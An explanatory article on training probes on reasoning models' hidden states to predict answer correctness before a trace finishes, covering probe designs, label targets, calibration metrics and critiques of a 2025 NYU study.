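# Predicting whether a reasoning model's answer will be right from its internal states before it finishes

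## Traces, hidden states, probes and what they can predict

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem the working may run to thousands of words. The model spends much of it searching for a solution. It tries one approach, reaches a candidate answer, tries another approach, and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Since 2025 several research groups have studied whether a model's internal states can predict, before it finishes writing, whether its answer will be right. Most of them train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes as it writes, then test how well the probe predicts success.

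With a reliable prediction, a developer could stop an attempt that is likely to fail or warn a user that an answer is probably wrong. The reported scores are often high, but a high score can have several causes. The probe may detect the quality of the particular attempt, or only how easy the problem is. It may detect an answer already written in the text, which any reader could check. It may also detect that the model has settled on an answer, which can happen even when the answer is wrong.

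### Traces and prefixes

A trace is the reasoning text that a model generates in one attempt at a problem, before its final answer. A prefix is the problem plus the trace up to some point. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and draws each one at random according to probabilities it has just computed. Two attempts at the same problem therefore give different traces, and one may lead to a correct answer while the other does not.

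A trace has no natural unit, so studies divide traces differently, and a result "at step 5" in one study has no exact counterpart in another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces at blank lines, then joined the paragraphs into chunks that each contained one intermediate answer, meaning a candidate answer to the original problem stated partway through. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, also split at blank lines but merged the blocks until every step had at least 400 tokens. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut traces at token counts from 16 to 8,192, regardless of the text's layout.

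### Hidden states

To choose its next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called a hidden state, and it is identified by its layer and token position. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) each had 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per layer, or about 131,000 numbers per token. A trace of 10,000 tokens in a model of that size would produce about 1.3 billion. Anyone training a small classifier has to choose which of these numbers to use.

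A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. Azaria and Mitchell tried several layers because they expected those near the input to process low-level features of the text and the last to be used mainly for choosing the next token. In one of their models, probes on the 20th layer distinguished true sentences from false ones with 71% average accuracy, compared with 64% for the last layer.

The token position also matters, because a hidden state in these models depends only on its own token and the ones before it. A probe on a prefix therefore cannot use information from later in the trace. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a single token's vector as containing context from earlier tokens in compressed and filtered form.

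As Subhnil and colleagues point out, the hidden states of a prefix are a deterministic function of its text. They therefore add no information to the text, and an ideal predictor given only the text could do at least as well as any probe. In practice, a probe has an advantage because the model has already done a great deal of computation on the text, and the probe can start from the result.

### From hidden states to a probability

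The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Geometrically, the probe learns one direction in the space of hidden states and measures how far each state lies along it.

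A small neural network puts one or more intermediate layers between the hidden state and the output, so it can respond to combinations of numbers that a weighted sum would miss. Zhang and colleagues use p = σ(ReLU(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When they searched over network sizes, they often ended up with no intermediate layer, which leaves a linear probe.

Both of these designs need a single vector as input, and a prefix has one for every token. The researcher can take the last token's vector or average them all. An attention probe learns the weighting instead. It has two learned vectors, a query *q* and a value vector *v*, and works in two stages:

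aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · hᵢ)

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · hⱼ)

The first line turns each token's match with the query into a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The second adds up the tokens' values using these weights to give a score, which σ turns into a probability. If three tokens' matches with the query are 0, 0 and 2 and their values are −1, 0 and 2, the weights are roughly 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, the score is 1.47 and the probability is 0.81. A plain average of the values would have given a probability of 0.58. *ReLope* (2026), which uses an attention probe to predict correctness, starts the query near zero so that training begins close to the plain average and moves away only as far as fitting the labels requires. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) runs several query-value pairs side by side and adds up their scores.

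How much pooling across tokens helps depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from prefixes of any length, which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would choose on multiple-choice questions. Averaged over positions, an attention probe was right 87.98% of the time and a linear probe on single tokens 31.85%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Their explanation is that no single token reliably holds the answer at an arbitrary point in a long trace. Linear probes were enough for Zhang and colleagues because they chose the position in advance, at the end of a chunk that contained an answer.

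Training works the same way for all three designs. The researcher collects traces, labels each hidden state or prefix, and adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A flexible probe might learn to solve the task itself. Boppana and colleagues checked this by training the same attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28.24%. Even when a probe is sound, its success does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compares such a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up something from outside.

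All of this requires the model's weights. A company that sells access to a model typically returns text, perhaps with some token probabilities, but not hidden states. To get those, a researcher has to run the model, or at least run a finished trace back through it, so the research relies on open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled versions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3. Boppana and colleagues could generate their traces through a commercial service, but they needed the weights to get the hidden states from every layer at every token. The developer of a closed model can probe it, as the work on Gemini illustrates, but outsiders can't check the result for themselves.

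### Five targets that are easy to confuse

A probe predicts whatever its labels record, and studies in this field use at least five kinds of label. The studies also differ in what they mean by "confidence". Zhang and colleagues use it for the predicted probability that an intermediate answer is right, Subhnil and colleagues for the probability that the final answer will be right, and Boppana and colleagues for how strongly the hidden states point to one option, whether or not that option is right.

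- Correctness of the intermediate answer: does the candidate answer just stated match the reference solution? This label exists only where the trace contains such an answer.
- Correctness of the final answer: does this attempt end in a right answer? The label *Y* is 1 or 0 and is the same at every step of the trace, because the trace has only one ending.
- Continuation value: if the model went on from this prefix many times, how often would it end in a right answer? This is a probability, and it changes from step to step.
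- Identity of the answer: which answer will the model give? Correctness plays no part in it.
- Difficulty: how often does this model solve this problem, over many fresh attempts? Bulut writes this pass rate as p_c. It belongs to the problem and the model together and is the same for every attempt.

An invented example shows how they can differ. The model is asked to work out 17 − 3 × (2 − 6), which equals 29. It succeeds in 7 of 10 fresh attempts, and a researcher samples 10 continuations after each step of the trace below.

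| Step | Text | Answer just stated is right | Final answer will be right | Continuation value | Answer the model will give | Pass rate of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (problem only) | none stated | no | 0.7 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2 − 6 = −4, times 3 is −12. 17 − (−12) = 29. | yes | no | 0.9 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Wait, I should check the signs. | none stated | no | 0.8 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | The product is 12, so this is 17 − 12. | none stated | no | 0.1 | 5 | 0.7 |
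| 4 | 17 − 12 = 5. The answer is definitely 5. | no | no | 0.0 | 5 | 0.7 |

The labels disagree most after step 1. The model has just written the right answer and would keep it in nine out of ten continuations, but this trace ends with a wrong one. A probe that outputs 0.9 here matches the continuation value exactly and is right about the intermediate answer, but it counts as a confident mistake when scored against the final label. No better probe could avoid this, because the token that spoils the attempt has not been sampled yet.

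After step 4, a probe trained to predict which answer the model will give should put nearly all its probability on 5, and it would be correct to do so. Someone who read that output as the chance of a right answer would greatly overestimate that chance. The pass rate stays at 0.7 throughout, so a predictor that output 0.7 in every row would provide no information about this particular attempt. A predictor that outputs each problem's pass rate can still score well over a mix of easy and hard problems, which makes difficulty the main rival explanation for high scores.

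A related quantity is the forced answer, which the model gives when the researcher cuts the trace and makes it answer at once. In the example, the forced answer might be 29 after steps 1 and 2, and 5 from step 3 on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can already produce the correct answer from whether that answer stays correct at every later point. After step 1, the correct answer is available but not stable, because the forced answer later changes to 5. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls the point where the model switches to its final answer a commitment boundary, which in the example is step 3.

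### Estimating the continuation value

Of the five targets, the continuation value has the most exact definition and costs the most to measure. Subhnil and colleagues write it as

V_t = E[Y | prefix up to step t]

which is the expected value of the final label over all the ways the model might continue. Nobody can enumerate those, so researchers sample *K* continuations and take the share that succeed. At step 0 the prefix is the bare problem, and V₀ is simply the pass rate. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, estimated that starting value from 30 sampled answers per question. They called it P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

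By definition, the current value of V_t equals its average value after the next step, taken over everything the model might write next. On a graph of V_t, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1, as at step 3 of the example, therefore means that the model has just written a step with a much lower value than the average. Subhnil and colleagues also use a sign error to illustrate such a fall. In their example, a trace sets up a valid approach, gets a sign wrong, and then develops the wrong branch.

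A probe can be trained to estimate V_t without sampling continuations. If 900 of a thousand traces that pass through nearly the same hidden state end in a correct answer, the single probability that best fits their final labels is 0.9, which is also the continuation value. Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data and a suitable loss function, a probe trained on final labels converges to the expected final label given the hidden states it receives. This equals V_t only if those hidden states retain everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome. A probe that takes in one layer, or one token per step, may well not meet that condition, and real training sets are finite.

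Sampling also introduces error. With *K* continuations and a true value of *V*, the standard error is √(V(1 − V)/K), or 0.25 when *V* is 0.5 and *K* is 4. Bulut, who started with four samples, calculates that at least three will succeed with probability 0.31 when the true success rate is one half. A threshold of three in four would therefore label many prefixes with even odds as promising. He took four more samples in the 148 ambiguous cases of his main cohort. With eight samples each, 55 cases looked effectively unsolvable (at most two successes), 38 looked solvable (at least six), and 55 stayed in between. The last group suggests that many middling values are real and that the chance of success from those prefixes is close to 50%, although eight samples still leave a wide margin of error.

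The estimate also depends on how long the continuations may run. Bulut allowed 1,024 reasoning tokens, plus extra tokens for the answer. In early tests, one of his models seemed to make sudden breakthroughs partway through its traces, but these occurred where the rest of the solution became short enough to fit within the limit. When he raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens.

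A continuation counts as a success if its final answer matches the correct one, even if, as Subhnil and colleagues note, it gets there by an invalid argument. Kadavath and colleagues give an extreme example, which they credit to Owain Evans. If a model were asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picked integers at random, it would appear to know the answer about 75% of the time.

### Ranking and calibration

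The scores in this literature measure two different virtues, and a probe can have one without the other. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct case a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S_correct > S_incorrect) + ½ Pr(S_correct = S_incorrect)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores themselves do not matter, only their order.

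A probe is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into bins, find the gap between each bin's average prediction and its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins of equal size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

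Suppose a probe scores five prefixes, of which two lead to right answers.

| Case | Predicted probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.90 | right | 0.0100 |
| C | 0.80 | wrong | 0.6400 |
| D | 0.75 | wrong | 0.5625 |
| E | 0.70 | wrong | 0.4900 |

In all six pairs of a right case and a wrong one, the right case has the higher score, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. For the calibration error (ECE), A and B go in one bin and the other three cases in another. Predictions in the first bin average 0.925 and both answers are right, a gap of 0.075. Predictions in the second average 0.75 and all three answers are wrong, a gap of 0.75. Weighting each gap by the number of cases in its bin gives an ECE of 0.48. The Brier score is 1.705 / 5 = 0.341, which is worse than always predicting 0.5.

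A developer who stopped the model whenever the probe reached 0.7 would accept all five answers, three of them wrong, while one who took only the two highest-scoring answers would get the two correct ones. A constant prediction of 0.4 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, which is lower (better) than the probe's, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it gives every case the same score. Rescaling the probe's scores without changing their order can correct its calibration and leave its AUROC unchanged, whereas rescaling a constant cannot produce a ranking.

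The same split appears in real data. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest predictor of P(IK) only on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.928 but a mediocre Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC a little, to 0.987, and lowered the Brier score to 0.042. Most of the gain was in the probabilities, since the predictor had already ranked the questions in nearly the right order.

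### History: 2022 and 2023

Research on this question began before reasoning models. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Separately, they trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. For this they retrained the whole model instead of training a probe on a frozen one. They also recognized that P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is. To test this, they compared two models on trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions that it alone got right, but only by about six percentage points. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell kept the model frozen and trained a small network on its hidden states for true and false sentences. On topics left out of the training, the network's average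 accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Researchers still disagree about what such classifiers detect. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tests the same design, attributes representations of truthfulness to superficial resemblance, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge. Both early studies made their main predictions at a fixed place, the end of a question or of a sentence. In a long reasoning trace, thousands of tokens separate the question from the answer, and the model may keep or drop candidate answers along the way, so the prediction can change during the attempt. Kadavath and colleagues had come close to studying this in one of their 2022 experiments. When they added part of a worked solution to a mathematics problem, P(IK) generally rose with the amount they revealed, and it rose less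 when the solution led to a wrong answer. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the answers that models reached within their own solutions.

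## Training a probe on intermediate answers

In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues at New York University and NYU Shanghai released a study of whether a reasoning model's hidden states reveal that an answer is right at the moment the model states it. They cut each trace into chunks, had a second model find and grade the answer in each chunk, took one hidden state per chunk, and trained a small classifier to predict the grade from that state. The choices made at each step affect what the probe learns, and later studies have criticized several of them.

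### Cutting the trace into chunks

To collect traces, the researchers gave each model a problem, told it to reason step by step, and let it write up to 30,000 tokens. They discarded any trace that reached this limit. They split the rest into paragraphs at blank lines and searched for seven expressions that often mark a new approach: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" and "to confirm". Each paragraph containing one of these expressions started a new chunk, which continued until the next such paragraph. They then merged each chunk that had no answer into a neighbouring chunk that had one. Chunks averaged roughly 270 to 380 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1,200 to 1,800 on problems from AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students.

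An NYU Shanghai article about the work of Zhang and colleagues quotes the start of a DeepSeek-R1 trace on what 1 + 1 equals. In the first paragraph, the model says it should double-check for a trick. In the second, it gives 2, considers 10 (the answer in binary), and ends by favouring "the standard answer" without repeating the number. In the third, which opens with "Wait", it considers 1 (the answer in Boolean algebra) and returns to 2. Under the keyword rule, the first two paragraphs form one chunk and the third starts another.

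Splitting on keywords is easy and repeatable, but keywords do not always mark where one attempt ends and the next begins. A model can drop an approach without using any of the seven expressions, which leaves two answers in one chunk under a single label. It can also write "wait" in the middle of a calculation, before it reaches an answer. Merging chunks that lack an answer fixes many of these false splits, but it cannot recover boundaries the keywords missed.

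### Grading the answers

Zhang and colleagues labelled the chunks of each trace with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave it the chunks and the reference answer, and asked it to return the result reached at the end of each chunk, if any, and indicate whether that result matched the reference. Chunks that contained only reflection got no label.

A language model can recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer, which simple text matching cannot. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources of labels for probes on short factual questions: a word-overlap measure, a trained scorer of factual consistency, and a Gemini model acting as judge. The judge's labels gave the highest AUROC.

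Even so, a judge makes mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues report no check of how often Gemini's labels were right. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded 96.62% of the time at locating the exact answer within a question-answer pair, but that is probably easier than labeling a long chunk of mathematics with several candidate numbers. Some researchers leave out doubtful cases. In one experiment, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) excluded 409 borderline cases of 1,603 before training its probes.

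The instructions to Gemini carry a larger risk. Gemini has to extract any result that a chunk reaches at its end and mark it wrong if it differs from the reference answer. Suppose a model is working out 17 − 3 × (2 − 6), which is 29, and a chunk ends with the correct statement that 3 × (2 − 6) is −12. Gemini could label this chunk wrong because −12 is not 29. If many labels are like this, a probe can score well by detecting whether a chunk completes the problem, without detecting any errors. Gemini also saw the reference answer while extracting the result, which could bias it toward the right number in a chunk that mentions several, as both chunks of the 1 + 1 trace do.

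### Choosing the hidden state

Zhang and colleagues represented each chunk by the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token, by which point the model has generated its answer.

The last layer is rarely the best one for a probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes for truth on every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Using it instead of the last layer lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085, with the largest reductions in the smaller models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* trained a probe for whether an error had spread through a solution, using a model that Zhang and colleagues also used, the 7B version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. That probe worked best at layer 20 of 28. Neither task is quite the same as grading an intermediate answer,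 but both results suggest that a probe on an earlier layer would have done somewhat better.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, object to using the last layer for a different reason. By the time a signal appears there, the model has finished its computation for that token, so a researcher who wants to change the reasoning has little left to change. This is a problem for interventions but not for a probe that only predicts correctness.

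The results are also hard to interpret because the design doesn't control for two other signals the probe could partly rely on. One is whether the model is about to recheck its work or wrap up. The last layer's hidden state feeds directly into the choice of the next token, and because of how the researchers cut the traces, the paragraph after a chunk usually contains "wait", "alternatively" or a similar expression, unless the trace is ending. The other is position in the trace, which could help if late answers are right more often, or less often, than early ones. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to estimate from single hidden states how far through its trace a model was, though less reliably on long traces.

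### Weighting the loss

The labels are unbalanced. For the five distilled models in the study, between 64% and 84% of the training chunks on GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems) contained a right answer. On AIME the range was 26% to 55%. Where 84% of the answers are right, a classifier that calls every answer right is 84% accurate and useless, and an ordinary loss gives it little reason to attend to the rare wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained with a weighted loss:

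L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ w α yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of chunks, yᵢ is 1 if the answer in chunk i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and pᵢ is the probe's probability that it is right. The weight w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and α is a scaling factor the researchers tuned. For the 8B distilled Llama on MATH, 77% of the training answers were right, so w is about 0.30. With α = 1, each right answer counts 0.30 times as much as each wrong one, so the two groups have equal total weight.

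The weighting has a side effect on calibration. Take a group of chunks whose answers are right with probability q. Setting the derivative of their expected loss to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = w α × q / (1 − q)

so the ideal probe multiplies the true odds by wα, and its probabilities are accurate only if wα equals 1. For the 8B Llama on MATH the tuning selected α = 2, which makes wα about 0.6. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then get a score of 0.71. In most of the other cases, too, the selected α brought wα closer to 1 than w alone. The tuning thus undid much of the weighting, which helps explain how probes trained this way can be reasonably well calibrated.

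For each model and dataset, the researchers searched 216 combinations of learning rate, α, weight decay and network size. The best probe was linear in 15 of 24 cases. This fits Srey and colleagues' comparison of probe designs on one model, in which more complex probes helped when the input was weak, such as a single entropy-like number, but added little when it was a full hidden state.

Zhang and colleagues chose among the combinations using a randomly selected validation set of chunks, so chunks from the same trace could appear in both the training and the validation data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question instead, because hidden states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues tested on separate problems, so the overlap between training and validation data does not directly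 inflate their published scores, but it may have favoured settings that let the probe succeed by recognizing a familiar problem.

### Results within each dataset

The study covered five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The datasets were GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of synthetic problems that combine logic with commonsense knowledge. In the main tests, each probe was tested on new problems from the dataset it had trained on. For AIME, the probes trained on contests from 1983 to 2024 and were tested on 2025.

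Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 for every model and dataset, and above 0.9 for the 32B distilled Qwen on AIME. But their tables on transfer between datasets list 0.67 for a probe trained and tested on KnowLogic. The same within-dataset scores appear in the tables for five different models, so they probably all belong to a sixth, the 8B distilled Llama. If so, the claim of "above 0.7" is slightly too high for that model.

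The score above 0.9 comes from a small test set. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and the researchers discarded five of the 32B model's traces for exceeding the length limit. That left 104 chunks from 25 problems. Answers within one trace tend to be right or wrong together, since the model often rechecks a result and confirms it, so the 104 chunks provide less evidence than 104 independent answers would.

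Published accuracies are hard to compare because the share of right answers varies between test sets. The table below compares five of them with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, shown in the last column. Precision is the share of answers predicted to be right that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the probe predicted to be right. The last column is calculated from the share of right answers in each test set, which can be roughly worked out from the probe's accuracy, precision and recall.

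| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Accuracy of the trivial rule (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B distilled Qwen, AIME | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 8B distilled Llama, MATH | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 8B distilled Llama, KnowLogic | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 8B distilled Llama, AIME | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The 32B Qwen's probe is far better than the trivial rule of giving every answer the more common label. The 8B Llama's probe has an accuracy of 0.85 on AIME, but calling every answer wrong would have done slightly better, because only about 12% of the test answers were right. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B predicted that nearly every answer was right. These two probes may still carry some signal, because accuracy depends on the cutoff, and a probe can rank answers well even if its cutoff is in the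 wrong place. AUROC is the better summary here because it measures the ranking without using a cutoff, but anyone who plans to act on the scores has to check the cutoff too.

AUROC does not account for problem difficulty, and Bulut points out that most studies of this kind, including this one, do not control for it.

The calibration results are also weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They describe the calibration error as below 0.1, but several AIME and MATH entries in their table reach 0.13 or 0.14. Small samples may partly explain the AIME errors. If 104 answers are split into ten bins, each bin has about ten, and even a perfectly calibrated probe would often show an error of around 0.1 by chance. The MATH test sets have thousands of chunks, so sampling noise cannot explain the MATH errors. The probes are fairly well calibrated in many cases, but the paper's phrase "highly calibrated"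 is too strong as a general description.

### Looking ahead within a chunk

In the main experiment, the probe runs after the model has stated its answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it could work earlier, using the 8B distilled Llama on MATH. They took hidden states from earlier paragraphs of a chunk and tried to predict whether the answer at the end of the chunk would be right.

| Position in the chunk | Accuracy |
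|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 74% |
| End | 79% |

The accuracies alone are weak evidence of early prediction, and so for the paper's conclusion that hidden states encode the correctness of future answers. Roughly 70% of the answers in this test set were right, so a rule that called every answer right would match or beat the probe at 10% and 50% of the way through. Accuracy rises steadily, and the five-point gain over the last stretch makes sense because the answer usually appears there. The early scores may still rank answers better than chance, since the weighted loss does not maximize accuracy. An AUROC at each position would show whether they do.

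Earlier answers also complicate the test. The 491 MATH problems yielded 3,380 chunks, about seven per problem, so about 85% of the chunks came after the model had already stated an answer. After a first answer, a reasoning model often goes on to check it. If the model has just reached 29 and begins a new chunk with "let me verify that", the next answer will probably be 29 too. A probe that correctly classified the previous answer as right or wrong would then appear to predict whether the next one will be right.

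Separating these possibilities requires removing prefixes that already contain an answer and comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only the text. The look-ahead test lacks these controls, but Kirin used both in a study of another kind of model, detecting phrases that state an answer and training a text classifier on the same opening tokens.

### Comparison with a non-reasoning model

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on a model that had not learned to write long reasoning traces. This probe predicted correctness less well than the probes on reasoning models, and they suggest that training on long traces may strengthen the signal. In their discussion, they more cautiously call the origin of the ability unclear.

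The caution is justified because the models differ in training and their probes also work from different text. A reasoning model's trace contains searching, checking and repeated answers, while an ordinary model writes a short solution and answers once. A chunk in which the reasoning model confirms the same result by two methods contains evidence of correctness that a short solution lacks, regardless of how the model processing it was trained.

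Srey and colleagues show that a change of text alone can alter a probe's performance. They kept the model fixed and prompted it to answer directly, to give a one-sentence explanation first, or to reason at length. On two multiple-choice datasets, probes generally did worst with the one-sentence explanation. Their performance partly recovered with long reasoning, and occasionally matched or beat their performance with direct answers. They suggest that a brief explanation adds stock phrases with little information about correctness, while a long one has more relevant content but may dilute it. With Google's Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems, reasoning improved both the model's accuracy and the probe's AUROC. Since the model was the same in every condition, a gap like the one Zhang and colleagues observed could arise without any effect of training.

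The token position may also have put the ordinary model at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues probed the last token of its response, but the answer may come earlier. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) located the exact answer within each response and probed the tokens in and around it, in both base and instruction-tuned models. The ordinary model also provides fewer training examples if it gives one answer per problem and the reasoning model gives seven. This difference is unlikely to matter much, since Srey and colleagues found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labelled examples.

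Ordinary models carry some signal about whether their answers will be right, even without training on long reasoning traces. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three such models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and could predict success on MATH from the hidden states of the question alone. Another model's hidden states predicted it equally well, so the signal may concern the question more than the model's own grasp of it. A fairer test of the effect of training on long traces would be to run identical traces through a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart, then train a probe on each set of hidden states. Because the text, answers and labels would be the same, any difference in the probes' accuracy would come from the models.

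### Unfinished traces, public benchmarks and causes

Nwadike and colleagues raise three further objections in an October 2026 paper. One concerns traces that never reach an answer. When they ran the 7B distilled Qwen on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its traces exceeded 10,000 tokens. That figure does not apply directly to Zhang and colleagues' results, because they set a 10,000-token limit only when they used the probe to stop the model early. They ran that test with another model on MATH, where traces are shorter. For the probe results, their limit was 30,000 tokens, and the 7B Qwen lost only one AIME problem.

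The objection is stronger for other parts of the data. On KnowLogic, 762 training problems remained for the 1.5B Qwen, compared with 996 for the 70B Llama. Reasoning models sometimes fail by running on without reaching an answer, and a developer using the probe would encounter such traces, but the published scores do not cover them.

Their second objection is that MATH was public before the companies trained these models. A model may have memorized some of the problems, and a probe could then detect recall instead of an assessment of the reasoning. The AIME results are some evidence against this. DeepSeek released its distilled models in January 2025, before the February contest, so they could not have trained on the 2025 problems. The probe for the 32B Qwen did very well on those problems, but the test had only 104 chunks. KnowLogic, which dates from March 2025, has a larger sample of problems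 that were probably new to the distilled models, and the probes were generally weaker there. That is consistent with memorization having helped on the older benchmarks, but logic problems may also be harder for a probe.

To rule out memorization, Nwadike and colleagues trained a model of only 3 million parameters from scratch on a number puzzle in which the solver combines some of six given numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. No target in the test data appeared in the training data. Linear probes still predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. The model is far smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and the puzzle is artificial, but the result shows that a strong correctness signal can exist without a memorized benchmark, which supports Zhang and colleagues on this point.

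The remaining objection is to the word "know" in the 2025 paper's title. Chen Zhao, one of its authors, said in the NYU Shanghai article that "models already have a sense of when they're right" but do not use it on their own. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues cite the tokens that a stopping rule based on the probe can save. Nwadike and colleagues reply that the study never tested whether changing the hidden states changes the reasoning. They tested this in their small model by adding a direction learned by a probe to its internal states during generation. When they added it at all 22 available attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), 3 of 256 problems went from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. Finding the direction in other ways or adding it elsewhere brought no consistent improvement. Adding a fixed vector is a crude intervention, so its failure does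 not prove that a model makes no use of the information.

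## Predicting the outcome before any answer is written

Zhang and colleagues' probes need an intermediate answer to grade, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches one. Other researchers predict the outcome after the model has processed the problem, when it has generated few tokens or none. They train their probes on whether the final answer was right, or on how often the model solves the problem.

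### What a probe can use at this point

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, in a stage called prefill. Most researchers use the hidden state of the last prompt token, because only that state can draw on the entire problem. *LLM Router* (2026) treats this state as an upper bound on the information available at any single position in the prompt.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, build one of the simplest possible probes from these states. They ask a model many questions and record which answers are right. They then average the hidden states of the questions it answered correctly (μ_true) and those of the questions it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

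w = μ_true − μ_false

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here *h* is the new question's hidden state and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. If hidden states had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0) and the midpoint (2, 1). A question at (2.5, 4) would score 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The method only estimates the two averages, so it needs little data. About 160 trivia questions were enough for a robust probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

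A probe on the prompt, whatever its design, cannot distinguish correct attempts at a problem from incorrect ones. The model has not yet sampled any tokens, so the hidden states are the same in every attempt, and every attempt gets the same score. The probe's AUROC among attempts at a single problem is therefore exactly 0.5. It can still do well over a mix of easy and hard problems, as can a predictor that outputs each problem's pass rate.

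The prompt's hidden states may encode the problem's topic and wording, how hard people would find it, or how hard it is for this model in particular. For an easy question, they may even encode the answer. Any of these could help a probe predict whether the model will be right, so researchers try to tell them apart by comparing the probe with predictors that have access to less information.

### How much the hidden states add to the question's text

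Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia questions, which the models answered without a reasoning trace. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for the confidence percentages the models gave when prompted.

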